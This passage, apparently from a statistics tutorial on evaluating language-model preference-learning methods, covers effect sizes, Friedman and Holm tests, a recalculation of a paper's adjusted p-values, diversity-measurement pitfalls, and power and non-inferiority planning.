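$X$ is a random run of the new method, $Y$ is a random run of the old one, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to score higher. Here the value is $6.5/9=0.72$, above the 0.71 that Guo and colleagues call large in the EvoPref study. With three runs per method and no true difference, one method or the other would show a "large" effect 40% of the time, so the effect size needs an interval too. It also doesn't measure how much the scores differ, since $\hat A_{12}$ would be 1 even if every new run beat every old run by only a tenth of a point.

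### Comparing several methods

The Friedman test asks whether any of several methods differ. It ranks the $k$ methods within each of $N$ seeds (or datasets), calculates each method's average rank $R_j$, and combines these into

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^kR_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

Suppose a researcher compares a new method with ORPO and DPO over six paired seeds. The average ranks are 1.17 for the new method, 2.17 for ORPO and 2.67 for DPO, where 1 is best. The squared average ranks add up to 13.17, so the Friedman statistic is 6 × (13.17 − 12) = 7.0, and the p-value is about 0.03. Some difference probably exists, but the test doesn't identify which methods differ. Ranks also discard the size of the differences, and *MARS* (2026) objects that a marginal win can therefore look the same as a substantial one.

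A common next step is to compare the methods' average ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against this because the result for two methods depends on which others are included in the comparison. In the example, the new method beats ORPO on five of the six seeds, and their average ranks differ by 1.0, or 1.7 standard errors. Adding a fourth method that always ranks between them would increase the difference to 1.67, or 2.2 standard errors, even though neither method's scores would change. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair separately, with the signed-rank test or a test that counts only wins.

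Testing many pairs makes false positives more likely. With seven independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 30%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050. The first passes and the second fails, so the third also fails, even though 0.040 is below its own limit. The researcher can also report adjusted p-values by multiplying the sorted values by 3, 2 and 1, then raising any result that is smaller than the one before it to match that one. This gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06.

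The choice of test depends on the pairing:

| Purpose | Paired runs | Unpaired runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two methods by ranks | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Mann-Whitney |
| Compare two averages | Paired t-test or sign-flip test | Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances |
| Compare several methods | Friedman, then signed-rank tests with Holm | Kruskal-Wallis, then Mann-Whitney tests with Holm |
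| Report the size of the effect | Average paired difference | Difference in averages, with Vargha-Delaney |

### EvoPref's results recalculated

Guo and colleagues ran each method with seeds 1 to 30, used signed-rank tests, and named Holm's as their correction. On RewardBench, which measures quality, they list seven raw p-values and seven adjusted ones. The Holm column below is an independent calculation from the raw values, and it doesn't match the published column:

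| EvoPref against | Raw p-value | Multiplier | Holm-adjusted | Published as adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO and KTO | Below 0.001 | 7, 6 and 5 | Below 0.007 | Below 0.001 |
| CMA-ES | 0.003 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| ORPO | 0.018 | 3 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| MOEA/D | 0.024 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| SMS-EMOA | 0.031 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

The multiplied p-values for MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA are 0.048 and 0.031, but Holm's rule raises both to 0.054 because the comparison with ORPO has already failed to reach significance. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, since even a raw p-value of 0.0175 for ORPO would give 0.0525. EvoPref's small quality advantage over its three closest rivals is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and the claim that it significantly outperforms every baseline doesn't hold under the correction that Guo and colleagues chose. A search in October 2026 found no corrected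 version of the paper, though a copy published elsewhere may differ.

The differences narrowly miss significance under Holm's correction. Hochberg's procedure, which is less strict but needs an assumption about how the tests depend on each other, would give 0.031 for all three rivals. But the signed-rank test treats the runs as paired, even though EvoPref's seeds control different random choices from ORPO's. The Mann-Whitney test does not assume pairing, and its p-values can be approximated from the published effect sizes because $\hat A_{12}$ is the test statistic $U$ divided by the number of comparisons between runs. Before correction, these p-values are 0.024 for ORPO (effect size 0.67), 0.06 for MOEA/D (0.64) and 0.11 for SMS-EMOA (0.62). After Holm's correction, the smallest is 0.07.

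The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile with the scores. DPO's median on RewardBench is 74.9%, higher than MOEA/D's 74.5%, yet EvoPref's effect size is larger against DPO (0.78) than against MOEA/D (0.64). This could happen if the spread between runs differed greatly between methods, but the paper doesn't report DPO's spread.

The Friedman statistic on RewardBench, 156.7 out of a possible 210, is strong evidence that the eight methods differ, but it doesn't show that EvoPref beats any particular alternative.

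The coverage result is much stronger. The p-value against ORPO is below 0.001, so it remains below 0.007 after a sevenfold correction. The two main results tables allow 46 comparisons between EvoPref and other methods, and even a 46-fold correction would leave the p-value below 0.046. The same holds for the collapse rate. Pairing hardly matters for coverage, because the two methods' interquartile ranges are far apart.

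These tests varied only the random seed. All 30 runs share one starting model, one preference dataset and one set of prompt clusters, so the p-value doesn't show that the advantage would persist if any of those changed. The p-value also can't correct for comparing an archive of adapters with a single model.

### Pitfalls in comparing diversity

Diversity scores can differ because the researcher treated the models differently. If one method's responses are poorer, some of their variety may consist of errors. To account for this, the researcher can measure both methods at several temperatures and compare their diversity at the same quality. Suppose the new method produces 2.6 effective answers with 80% of responses acceptable, and the old one produces 2.1 with 84% acceptable. If raising the temperature brings the old method to 2.6 and 80%, the new method has no advantage over changing a sampling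 setting. The researcher should choose the temperatures using separate prompts, so that chance variation in the test results doesn't affect the match.

Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to make scores less noisy, but Miller advises against this even for measuring accuracy. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature is worse for measuring diversity, because it reduces the variation between responses that the researcher wants to measure.

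The comparison also requires the same number of responses from each model, and a quality filter can make the numbers unequal. If 15 responses from one model and eight from the other pass the filter, the researcher can draw eight of the 15 at random, calculate the diversity score, and average it over many such draws.

A researcher who picks a coverage cut-off after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. Suppose an old method has 59% accuracy on every prompt cluster and a new one has 61%. With a cut-off of 60%, coverage is 0% for the old method and 100% for the new one. With a cut-off of 55% or 65%, they tie. Fixing the cut-off beforehand prevents this, and plotting coverage at every cut-off lets readers see how much the result depends on the one chosen.

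Researchers can also choose among many diversity measures. With ten independent measures and no real difference, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. If a paper reports only that one, correcting the published p-values can't fix the result. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, deal with this by writing down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. They label every result as primary (planned and corrected with Holm), secondary (planned but uncorrected) or exploratory (unplanned), so readers can tell how much searching preceded it.

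Their experiments on training models to solve mathematics problems also show that the result of comparing two methods depends heavily on what is held equal. Rewarding intermediate steps was ahead of the standard method after the same number of training updates, but ended 14.3 points behind when both had generated the same number of tokens. A way of choosing training prompts improved accuracy by 0.8 points on one model and 1.7 on another, but after they doubled the standard method's initial learning rate, that method came within half a point of it. A new diversity method should likewise be compared with a baseline that has had the same budget and been tuned as carefully.

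### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether soft preference learning, which weights entropy separately from closeness to the reference model, preserves minority answers better than DPO. Both methods start from the same model and train on the same preference data. For each seed, they also use the same initial adapter and batch order, so the runs are paired.

To measure diversity, the researcher uses 400 contested prompts held out from training and tuning, with votes split between 60/40 and 80/20. Each model writes 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1 with no cut-off. A classifier that doesn't know which method produced a response labels the position it takes, and people who hold the minority view check a sample of the labels. The primary outcome is the share of responses that give the minority's answer. Unlike entropy, this share isn't biased by the number of responses.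 If 30% of voters on average hold the minority view, a rise from 5% to 10% brings the model closer to the voters' split, but a rise to 45% would overshoot it. The researcher therefore also measures the average distance from the vote shares as a secondary outcome.

The next decision is how many runs to pay for. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For comparing two finished models on $n$ questions, Miller gives

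$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, $\omega^2$ is the variance between questions in the models' true difference, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the noise in single answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. The values of $z$ are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. In Miller's example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have no noise, and have a correlation of 0.5 between models. Miller uses $\omega^2=1/9$ and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the stated variances and correlation give $\omega^2=1/12$, which reduces the number to 727.

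The formula has no term for seeds, so it can't be used to plan a comparison of methods. For that, the researcher can use the variance formula with four terms. Detecting a difference $\delta$ with 90% power requires a standard error of at most $\delta/(1.96+1.28)$. With the illustrative standard deviations from before, the smallest detectable differences are:

| Seeds per method | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Smallest detectable difference |
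|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 6.6 points |
| 3 | 400 | 160 | 6.6 points |
| 3 | 4,000 | 16 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 400 | 16 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 16 | 3.7 points |

The figures for three seeds are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the researcher knows the variance between seeds. If a gain of 5 points is the smallest that matters, ten seeds and 400 prompts are enough. However, the standard deviations used in planning come from a pilot study, and a small pilot estimates them imprecisely. A standard deviation of 3 points measured from three seeds is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.6 to 19. If the true value were 5, ten seeds and 400 prompts could detect only differences of 6.1 points or more, so it is safer to plan for a standard deviation above the pilot's estimate.

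The researcher must also show that quality hasn't fallen, which calls for a non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is that the new method is worse by at least a stated margin, and the researcher looks for evidence against it. An ordinary test of difference isn't enough, because a small study may be too imprecise to detect a real loss. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points in the share of responses that judges rate acceptable. The new method passes if the lower end of a 90% interval for the difference in quality (new minus old) is above −2, which is a one-sided test at the 5% level. Singh and colleagues use a two-sided version, in which the difference must lie within 1 or 2 points of zero.

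If the true difference in quality is zero, 90% power requires a standard error of at most $2/(1.645+1.28)=0.68$ points. The calculation assumes that the difference has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds and 20 points between prompts, plus 40 points of noise for each combination of seed and prompt. With ten seeds and one response per prompt, this takes about 1,530 ordinary prompts, so the plan uses 1,600. If soft preference learning truly lowers quality by half a point, the requirement rises to about 3,400 prompts. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results and explain why users wouldn't mind a loss of that size.

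The claim requires both tests to succeed, so neither needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Requiring both lowers power, however. Two independent tests with 80% power each would both succeed only 64% of the time, compared with 81% for two tests with 90% power.

The researcher averages the ten paired differences and bootstraps over seeds and prompts to calculate the intervals. Suppose the minority's share of responses is 6 points higher with soft preference learning, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8, and quality is 0.6 points lower, with a 90% interval of −1.7 to 0.5. Both tests succeed, so the researcher can claim that, for this starting model and dataset, the new method preserves more minority answers while losing less than 2 points of quality. If quality had been 1.2 points lower with the same precision, the interval would have reached −2.3. The researcher could still claim the gain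 in minority answers, but could not rule out a quality loss of more than 2 points.
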